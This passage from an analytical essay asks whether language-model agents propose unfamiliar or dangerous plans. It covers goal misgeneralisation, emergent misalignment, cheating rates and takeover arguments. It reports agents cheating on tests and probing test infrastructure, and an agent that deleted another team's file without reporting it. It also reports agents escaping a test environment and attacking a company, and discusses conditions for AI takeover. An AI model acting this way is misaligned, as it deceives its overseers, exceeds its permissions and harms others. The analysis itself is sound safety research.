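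The gap has since narrowed further. *Planning in the LLM Era*, by Katz, Kokel and colleagues, cites a 2025 evaluation in which GPT-5 solved nearly as many standard problems as LAMA, a strong search-based planner. GPT-5 still did worse when names in the problems were disguised, and it used vastly more computing power than LAMA. GPT-5 is now an old model, so the gap may be smaller today.

This progress weakens one argument for P4. If models could plan only when the wording was familiar, they would mostly fail in strange situations, and a failing agent rarely carries out an elaborate new plan. As models get better at disguised problems, developers can rely less on incompetence to keep an agent from doing something new. But we can't tell from these success rates whether the failed attempts were familiar plans used in the wrong place or nonsense.

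### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The third outcome is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its developers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave it its standard name and included some of the first experimental demonstrations.

The researchers' best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another game, an agent needed keys to open chests, and its training levels had more chests than keys. In levels with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

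Every reward in CoinRun was correct, which distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level, so training could not favour one goal over the other. Researchers could tell which goal the agent had learned only by testing it on a level that separated the two.

Language models can make the same kind of mistake. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in another paper called *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave the model Gopher a prompt with examples of an assistant working out sums. Each sum had two unknowns, and the assistant asked for their values before answering. When a sum had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher still asked a needless question, such as what 6 was, before giving the answer. Because every example had unknowns, the prompt was consistent both with always asking questions and with asking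 only when information was missing.

Gopher's question is harmless, and it could equally be called a familiar plan in the wrong place. The CoinRun agent more clearly had a goal, because it adjusted its jumps to the obstacles it met and still ended up in the same place. It also supports Millidge's claim in a narrow sense, because it kept running to the right as it always had. But a developer reassured by that would have been wrong about the result that mattered.

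A goal that carries over from training can make even an unfamiliar plan likely. No file was off limits in the shop agent's training, so making the test pass never conflicted with leaving forbidden files alone. If the agent learned only the simpler goal of making the test pass, the read-only file would reveal the difference, as the moved coin did. Changing the permissions would be new for the agent, but it would serve the goal learned in training. P4 could therefore fail for plans because past behaviour persists at the level of goals. It is hard to know how often this happens in large models, since researchers can only guess at a network's goal from its behaviour.

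### Narrow training with broad effects

The game-playing agents had a goal that fitted their training. In other experiments, training on one subject changed how a model behaved on very different subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked the model general questions unrelated to code. On eight questions the researchers had selected, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans.

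Neither earlier version of "previous behaviour" predicts this. GPT-4o hadn't answered such questions that way, and the fine-tuning examples contained no such answers. In the same study, training on the same kind of code didn't make the model hostile when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This suggests that the model learned something about what sort of assistant would write each text, and an assistant that secretly puts its users at risk might also wish them harm. The pretraining text is full of such characters, so the result is compatible with P2, but it contradicts the version of P4 on which a model keeps any habits that training didn't address.

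*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) describes stranger cases. After fine-tuning on outdated names of birds, a model behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model only on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second *Terminator* film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator.

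The researchers designed these datasets to produce striking effects, so their results don't establish how often ordinary training does the same. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes some evidence from more ordinary training. In Anthropic research from August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

This makes it harder to characterise an agent before deployment, as Millidge hopes to do. A developer who inspected the 6,000 programming examples would have found bad code but nothing about enslaving humans. The effect depended on what the examples had in common with the rest of the model's training, which inspecting the new data alone could not reveal.

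### How an agent creates its own unfamiliar situation

An agent can end up in an unfamiliar context even when its task is ordinary, because each action changes what it reads next. If the shop's agent wrongly notes that the discount function is broken, that note becomes part of its input. It may then rewrite the working function, and the resulting error messages become part of its input too. After twenty such turns, it is reading a history that no competent programmer would have produced.

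Even a small error rate adds up over a long task. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a mistake, the probability that 100 steps contain no mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. But one mistake may also lead to others. A car that imitates good drivers learns from recordings of cars that are almost always in their lane, so if it drifts towards the edge of the road, it has few examples of how to get back.

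Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose an agent imitates an expert and errs with an average probability of ε per step in the situations the expert meets. The task has T steps, and each step costs at most 1. The chance that the agent leaves the expert's path at some point is at most T × ε. Once it has, the worst that can happen is that it pays the full cost of 1 on every step, which comes to at most T. The extra cost is therefore at most

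T × ε × T = T²ε

so a task ten times as long can have a limit a hundred times as high.

The limit describes the worst case, and an agent that can notice and repair its mistakes does much better. The table compares two made-up agents that each have a 1% chance per step of leaving the right path. One never returns, and the other has a 20% chance of returning at each step. The last two columns give the average number of steps off the path.

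| Steps in the task | Limit T²ε | Never recovers | Recovers 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 901 | 47 |

The agent that recovers soon accumulates bad steps only in proportion to the length of the task. At the hundredth step it is on the right path about 95% of the time, compared with 37% for the other agent. Success on long tasks therefore depends at least as much on recovery as on a low error rate. One participant in the discussion of Millidge's essay similarly said that, in planning, small errors in long predictions grow so fast that practical systems have to watch the results and adjust.

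Developers can train a model to recover from its mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011 to let the learner act, ask an expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and add the answers to the training data. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect without an expert, because the model practises in contexts that its own actions produced. When such a model reads a failed test and tries something else, it is doing what it did many times in training. The quadratic limit therefore applies most directly to a base model, which learned by continuing text that people had written. It applies less to current agents, although reinforcement learning prepares them only for the kinds of trouble they got into during training.

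A record of past attempts can also make an agent behave worse, even when the record includes a correction. In experiments where Vaid changed only the label on a teammate's cheat, nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most also copied one labelled as rejected. The effect carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. These agents were reading a teammate's work and might treat their own failed attempts differently, but an agent that keeps its history in its input may still copy a rejected plan.

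Groups of agents can produce large amounts of text that no developer chose for them to read. Faisal writes that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test sent each other over 70,000 messages, although the test was meant to keep them apart. They used an unapproved bulletin board, looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

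### Cheating rates and incidents in 2026

The broadest recent measurements of unintended behaviour come from tests of cheating. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking test puts an agent through 25 scenarios and measures the average share of runs in which it cheats. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The table lists some of the 20 models, with figures from Gray Swan and from Faisal, who covered the launch.

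| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the large ones show that sampling actions from a learned distribution doesn't by itself make an agent cheat, because all these agents sample this way and some hardly ever cheat in these scenarios.

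Instructions also affect which plans agents try. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and checked all 1,518 runs individually. Without an instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. With the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under a prompt meant to prevent it. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's own infrastructure, so discouraging a familiar plan can shift agents towards less familiar ones.

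AISI, the British government's institute for testing advanced AI, has seen the same behaviour. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules in the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases outside dedicated tests of cheating in which Claude worked around restrictions or took actions on real websites that it shouldn't have, with minimal real-world impact.

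We can't tell from Gray Swan's rates or Anthropic's cases how far these situations were from the models' training. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so a model is unlikely to have seen a particular scenario. But it may have practised on hundreds of similar ones and been rewarded for the same shortcut. In that case, a high cheating rate would show the model repeating past behaviour in a familiar situation, which wouldn't test P4. If the model had never cheated in training, the same rate would be strong evidence against P4. To distinguish these cases, developers would have to publish how often each model cheated on comparable tasks during training, as Wang and colleagues did for their specification models.

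## Whether dangerous plans would go unproposed

A developer who accepts the four premises might conclude that an agent is unlikely to plan a catastrophe. If the agent gets its ideas from a distribution learned from human text, and its training contained no plan for seizing power or killing people on a large scale, it should hardly ever think of one. This reasoning is a reply to an older argument that almost any plan that achieves something difficult enough is dangerous, whatever produces it.

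### A random plan that works

In 2023 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked readers to imagine drawing a random plan from all those writable in a formal language, with short plans more likely than long ones. The readers know only that the plan would achieve some enormously ambitious goal, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Bensinger claims that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, even without malice. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes possible threats, and people both use resources and pose threats. Bensinger therefore attributes the danger to the task itself, and expects machine learning to produce plans more like these random ones than like those of a civilisation of very clever people.

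The argument depends heavily on weighting plans by length. Suppose each extra bit of length halves a plan's probability. If a plan that ignores people's interests takes 1,000 bits to write and one that protects them takes 1,100, the first is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely. An earlier version of the argument, in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, relies on the pursuit of a goal taking few bits to specify and human values taking many. The essay applies this even to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. If asked how to cure cancer, the oracle might return a plan in which agents acquire power in ways people wouldn't like.

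But the number of bits depends on the language used to describe the plan. A language model also defines a code, in which a plan with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a plan with probability one eighth takes three bits. People who write about curing cancer nearly always assume that the cure shouldn't kill the public, so in this code the lethal plan may be the one that needs the extra bits. One critic of Bensinger similarly argued that every training process amounts to random sampling from some distribution, so Bensinger's argument needs a claim about which distribution. Another saw no reason why lethal plans should dominate even the length-weighted distribution if plans only have to succeed.

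Alex Turner developed this criticism in January 2026. On Turner's account, any prediction of dangerous plans assumes a plan-generating function f, which takes the set of possible plans and returns the one the AI will use. People who place the danger in the task assume, often without noticing, that

f(Plans) = arg max_p P(success | p)

A different f might be limited to safe plans and select the one most likely to succeed. Suppose the best plan would work 90% of the time but kill bystanders, and the best safe plan would work 70% of the time. The world determines both probabilities, and Turner calls the gap of 20 percentage points the alignment tax. Whether an AI accepts the lower chance of success depends on f. The task alone accounts for the danger only if no safe plan exists, as with the goal of torturing everyone forever. Turner concludes only that nobody can predict a powerful AI's plans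 without a view on how it selects them, not that such an AI will be safe. P1 to P3 amount to such a view, and P4 adds that f works the same way in new situations.

A commenter replied that facts about most successful plans can still be informative, and compared them to facts about gases. If someone closes an ordinary door between two containers holding 10,000 gas molecules in total, the chance that more than 55% end up on one side is about 10⁻²³. That is enough to explain why a particular person with a particular door will fail to get more than 55% on one side, even though a device that lets molecules through in only one direction could in principle do it. On this view, someone has to show that an AI does have a safer distribution over plans, not just that it could.

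Ben Garfinkel offers an opposing comparison. Most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but this is no reason to expect a car from a factory not to work. Training is similarly selective. In the earlier ten-step example, it supplied 39 of the 43 bits needed to find the good plan. But those bits selected for success, and training selects against harm only where the data or the reward distinguish harmful successes from harmless ones. The gas comparison may therefore still hold for harms that no reward ever penalised.

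*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines a related claim about random goals. It represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a probability distribution that favours no outcome over any other and rules none out. Suppose one option lets the agent choose later between two outcomes, while another commits it to a third. The agent is equally likely to prefer any of the three, so the first option is better with a probability of two thirds. If the first option instead leaves 99 outcomes open, the probability is 99%. If each option leaves two outcomes open, with none shared, neither option is more likely to be better. Tarsney proves that no goal that is useful in this general way can rank all the options an agent might face, and concludes that such arguments predict most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The arguments also start from ignorance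 about the agent's goals, whereas developers know something about a model trained on human writing.

### Plans the agent rejects and plans it overlooks

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, lists conditions an AI must meet before it would rationally try to take over the world. It must be able to plan, act on its plans, stick to them and care about outcomes far enough ahead. Its search must also include a takeover plan, a condition Carlsmith calls takeover-inclusive search. If the four premises are true, they give a reason to think this last condition fails.

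A dangerous plan can go unproposed for two different reasons. Someone who goes to fetch a coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would dismiss the idea at once if it came up. Carlsmith contrasts this with a sociopath who feels no guilt and could profitably rob an elderly neighbour, but never thinks of it. The sociopath would go ahead if a friend suggested the robbery, so the neighbour is safe only as long as the idea doesn't come up.

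The difference is easy to miss in tests, because both kinds of agent behave well. Suppose harm requires an agent to propose a plan, choose it and succeed. The two made-up agents below are equally safe until another source supplies the plan.

| | Seldom thinks of the plan | Often thinks of it, nearly always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of proposing it | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 |
| Chance of choosing it once proposed | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |
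| Chance of succeeding once chosen | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Harm per run | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Harm per run if someone supplies the plan | 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ |

The plan could come from a user, a web page, another agent or a scaffold that asks for unusual ideas, as PlanSearch does. It could also come from a second model that never acts. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that models which only plan and forecast may be harmless themselves but would make an agent that can consult them much better at achieving its goals. A developer can test which kind of agent they have by putting the plan in the prompt, provided the agent doesn't recognise the test and behave better because of it.

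Refusal can also be temporary. Suppose an agent values its best harmless option at 0.9, a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. It should attempt a takeover only if it thinks the chance of success is above 90%. If it also objects to the lies it would have to tell, and this lowers the value of an attempt by 0.05, the threshold rises to 95%. A weak agent would turn the plan down either way, but a much stronger one with the same values might not. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI catastrophe depends heavily on the assumption that takeover will be very easy, and that an agent's incentives are much less clear without it. But Carlsmith also expects planners smarter than people to consider takeover by default, because they will understand how it could be done.

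Some observers think current models don't consider takeover because it doesn't fit the role they play, and not only because they are too weak. A model that continues the text of a helpful assistant may be no more likely to plan world domination than an office worker is. These observers point out that models often misjudge their own abilities, so if weakness were all that held them back, some should by now have overestimated themselves and tried. Opponents reply that current models have less coherent goals than people do, so their restraint is weak evidence about how more capable systems would behave. If the role explanation is right, the protection depends on the prompt, since a prompt that calls for a different character makes different plans likely.

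### Byrnes's dilemma

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that imitation makes a system mild, but he still expects disaster. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) discusses artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that could found and run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences unaided. Actions chosen at random would almost never achieve such things, so there must be some explanation of how the AI finds the rare actions that do. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

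Byrnes distinguishes two ways an AI can choose actions. One is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same. Byrnes believes that language models get almost all their abilities this way, and that they aren't ruthless because most people aren't. The other, which he calls consequentialism, combines preferences about the future with a search for actions that satisfy them. Planning programs and much of reinforcement learning work this way. A search for whatever scores best isn't limited to methods the designers would approve of. If they penalise lying, for example, the AI learns to avoid being caught, because undetected lies aren't penalised.

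On this argument, if language models keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and someone will eventually build another kind of AI that does. If developers instead push language models that far, they will have to use consequentialism, which will make the models ruthless too. Byrnes thinks the first outcome is more likely. In both cases, the most capable systems will lack the protection that P1 to P3 seem to offer.

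Victor Levoso objected that a good enough imitation of people would include their ability to invent. People developed writing and science without examples to copy, so a system that can't invent in this way is imitating them badly. On this view, the obstacle to invention is current training methods rather than imitation itself, and a better imitator might invent as people do while keeping their social instincts.

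Byrnes replied with a test in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they build new sciences as humanity did. To do so, the models would repeatedly have to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks errors would pile up unless those decisions depended on something outside the models' own opinion, in effect an objective. As the models learned more from ideas selected in this way, the influence of human text would fade. If they produced as much new training text each century as people had written beforehand, human text would make up a tenth of the total after nine centuries and a hundredth after 99.

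In March 2026 Byrnes defended the claim about imitation in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Suppose a developer removes everything about linear algebra from a model's training text, then puts textbooks on the subject in its input. Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve tricky problems that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model has only a fixed number of layers to work through such a chain for each token. A student changes over months of studying the same books, but the model's parameters stay the same and it has to process the books anew at every token.

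The argument's weak point is that a model can write notes for itself. Once it has worked something out, it can write an explanation that its early layers process quickly, so later tokens can build on it. Byrnes answers that such notes are only more textbook material for the model to read. One commenter thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write notes suited to how it reads, and another pointed to recent methods that turn a document into changes to the parameters. The commenters had no experiment to settle the matter because, according to Byrnes, nobody had tried removing linear algebra from a model's training data.

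Others denied that there are only two explanations. A model could train on its own best reasoning, or developers could repeat character training, which teaches a model to behave like a decent person, throughout later learning. If character training made up 5% of the examples at every stage, later learning could not dilute it below 5%, though nobody knows whether 5% would be enough. People are a difficult case for Byrnes, since they pursue goals well enough to have built civilisation and mostly aren't ruthless. Byrnes answers that evolution gave people social instincts, and that a way to build something similar into AI probably exists but researchers haven't found it.

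Results from later in 2026 challenge the claim that current models can't go far beyond human data. By August, OpenAI's Astra had solved ten problems on which, according to OpenAI as quoted by Willison, there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude, described by Rubinstein and Yates, followed in November. Byrnes could answer that a proof, however hard, isn't a new science, or that reinforcement learning produced these abilities, as the second half of the dilemma allows. The second answer implies that the models should be getting ruthless, but the evidence for that is uneven, since cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests varied enormously between models. However, a ruthless agent might behave well whenever it suspected that someone was watching.

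Byrnes has named results that would be hard to explain. Byrnes would definitely be confused if a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no human text, turned out not to be ruthless, and probably also if a well-behaved model's reasoning no longer resembled any language. A weaker sign would be trained models that reliably produce answers with a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under the base model, however cleverly one samples. This last result connects the dilemma to the pass@k dispute.

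In a later post, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes argues that a model learns something from every token it imitates but needs vastly more tokens to learn the same amount from rewards. A reward of 1 or 0 provides at most one bit per attempt, even if the attempt takes thousands of tokens. This supports the view that models get most of their knowledge from human text. It is much less reassuring about which plans they choose, because raising a plan's probability from one in a thousand to one half takes only about ten bits. A model could therefore learn nearly everything it knows by imitation and still learn from rewards which plans to prefer.

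### Dangerous plans in human text

Even if P1 to P4 were all true, they would make dangerous plans rare only if the training data lacked such plans, and it contains many. People have written about how frauds worked and how plotters carried out coups, and novelists and screenwriters have described in detail how AI might take over the world. Suppose the owner of the online shop asks the agent to increase revenue by Friday. The implications of P2 and P3 for a harmful answer depend on how new that answer has to be.

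| Harmful plan | What training lacked | Does P3 make it improbable? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fee that customers won't notice | Only the details of this shop | No |
| Show the fee only to customers who have never asked for a refund | Perhaps the combination | Each such plan, but not the whole class |
| Use a method of deception that nobody has described | A component | Probably |

P3 helps most with the last row, but the other rows already cover a great deal of harm. Byrnes points out in a comment that Stalin gained dictatorial control over some 200 million people with a single human-level intelligence, and historians have described at length how it happened. An agent that could only recombine the historical record could still draw on those accounts. Carrying out such a plan would be harder than proposing it, since Stalin needed many helpers and many years.

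A developer could try to remove dangerous texts from the training data. This would make it harder for the model to learn specific facts, but it is less likely to remove a general idea. In the grammar experiments described earlier, a model still learned a construction from related ones after researchers had removed every direct example. Similarly, a model could learn about deceiving customers from texts about bluffing at cards or surprise parties, or from most detective stories. Removing all text about deception would leave the model unable to predict people well or recognise fraud.

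Imitation also reproduces the variety among the people in the text. If one in a thousand of the characters who might plausibly be writing would cheat the customers, an accurate imitator cheats in about one in a thousand runs, or 10,000 times in ten million. Readers of Byrnes's essay made a related objection, that history is full of cruelty by people who weren't sociopaths. Byrnes agreed that someone can be kind to friends and cruel to enemies. Imitation is therefore mild only on average, and how mild it is depends on whom the model is imitating and how that person regards the people affected.

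Stories about AI are a special case, because developers usually tell a model that it is an AI. The hostile AI character that appeared in the experiments on emergent misalignment probably came from such stories, so the experiments made an already learned character more likely rather than creating a new one.

### Predicting people and thinking like them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that training on human text need not limit a system to roughly human ideas. Predicting a text can be harder than writing it, as with the line that factors 8,051. Yudkowsky adds the example of a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles a text into a short code. Anyone can compute the code from the text, but designers try to make it infeasible to recover the text from the code. If a web page lists each code before its text, a perfect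 predictor has to recover the text. The results section of a scientific paper is similar, because its author only had to report what happened, while a predictor has to work it out.

An actress who plays an error-prone person also has to guess which errors that person would make, and guessing them correctly doesn't make her equally error-prone. Yudkowsky concludes that GPT models face a harder task than being human, so it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking as humans do. If he is right, a model that writes a fraudster's lines might be able to plan a better fraud than the novelist who invented the character could, and its way of thinking need not include the novelist's scruples.

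Several readers accepted the examples but rejected the conclusion. One complained that the essay's argument is about the training task but it ends with a claim about the trained model. Another thought the difficulty of the two tasks couldn't be compared without specifying how well each must be done. Perfectly predicting the signals from a person's retina would also be harder than being human, yet people get by with imperfect predictions. Yudkowsky's defenders read the essay more narrowly, as claiming that training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. The critics accepted this claim. It removes one reason to expect a ceiling on what models can plan, but it doesn't show how any actual model thinks.

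Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that such labels confuse the task a system was trained on with how it thinks. If a language model only predicts the next token, then in the same sense a person only predicts the next sensation, and nobody would use that to work out what a person might plan. This counts against Yudkowsky, who infers from the training task that a model's thinking is alien, and equally against anyone who infers from it that a model is harmless.

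A reader of Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* preferred to call the trained model a simulator, meaning a predictive model that can be run repeatedly to generate whatever its learned distribution makes likely. On this view, a dangerous plan appears when a character who would make one fits the text so far, and a developer can reduce the risk by controlling which characters appear. On Yudkowsky's view, this might not be enough, since the predictor behind the characters could have abilities and habits of its own. Both views are harder to apply to models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards results rather than prediction.

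### The paperclip order

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) describes an imaginary text predictor with almost every property that people find reassuring. It has no wants, keeps no memory between runs, and can think for only about ten seconds in human terms. Its user needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow and asks for the best way to get them. The model recommends two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program. The program prompts the model to list ideas for getting paperclips and to write code for each idea, then runs all of the code.

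The user reads the program, decides not to run it and follows the original advice. Veedrac then describes what could have happened if the user had run it. The program might have crashed, because the model had to invent the command for calling itself, or it might have placed a dozen orders. In the worst case, some of the many calls to the model would detect that nothing was coordinating them and generate better versions of the program, which would spread to other computers and improve themselves further.

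The model suggested an agent, without any wish to become one, because it had been asked for something effective and a program that calls a language model in a loop is an effective tool. Veedrac concludes that restricting the model's motives isn't enough, since good answers to hard questions will often involve powerful tools, some of them dangerous.

In 2022 few people had built such loops. Today every scaffold contains one, so the program no longer requires any idea missing from training, and P3 gives no reason to expect it to be rare. The later steps of the story are much more speculative. If working code, coordination between the calls and access to other machines each had a probability of 1 in 100, about one run in a million would lead to the disaster. Those figures are invented, and the story contains no better ones. It shows how a harmless predictor could propose something dangerous,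 but it gives no basis for estimating how often that would happen.

*Using predictors in corrigible systems* advises against treating plans that create new agents as a separate class, because a plan that creates no agent needs securing as well. A developer who checked only for plans that create agents could therefore miss dangerous ones. Veedrac makes the same point with the example of a model that only gives advice on running a paperclip factory but ends up helping its owner invent self-replicating machines.

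### From proposal to action

Veedrac's user was safe because a person read the program before it ran. In a language-model agent, the scaffold often runs a command as soon as the model writes it, which leaves no time between proposing and acting. The agent can still propose an action in its reasoning without taking it, as when the shop's agent mentioned changing the total that the test expected. Whether someone is hurt may then depend on the next few tokens, or on whether the scaffold asks a person to approve certain commands.

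This suggests that P1 supports a better argument for safety than the one about rare plans. If an agent's candidate actions come out as text, people and other programs can read them before they take effect. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue that agents built around language models are easier to align than agents trained purely by reinforcement learning, partly because people can give them goals and read their plans in ordinary language. This argument can hold even if dangerous plans are likely, but the text must match what the agent does, and agents in the tests by Oota and colleagues often failed to carry out the plans they had written. A reviewer must also be able to recognise a harmful plan, which is easy if the plan includes a hidden fee and hard if every step looks normal.

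P4 becomes relevant when people push an agent for more than it first offers. Suppose the shop's agent responds to the request for more revenue by suggesting a discount on slow-selling stock, and the owner, like Veedrac's user, asks for a better way. Each such request favours plans that look more effective, and moves the agent closer to the function in Turner's formula that depends only on success. If 1% of the agent's first answers would deceive customers, but deceptive plans look better than honest ones, an owner who asks for ten independent answers and keeps the most promising will get a deceptive plan almost 10% of the time. Tests that stopped at the first answer would have put the rate at 1%. A quantiliser would limit this pressure by design, but an impatient owner can keep asking for better plans.
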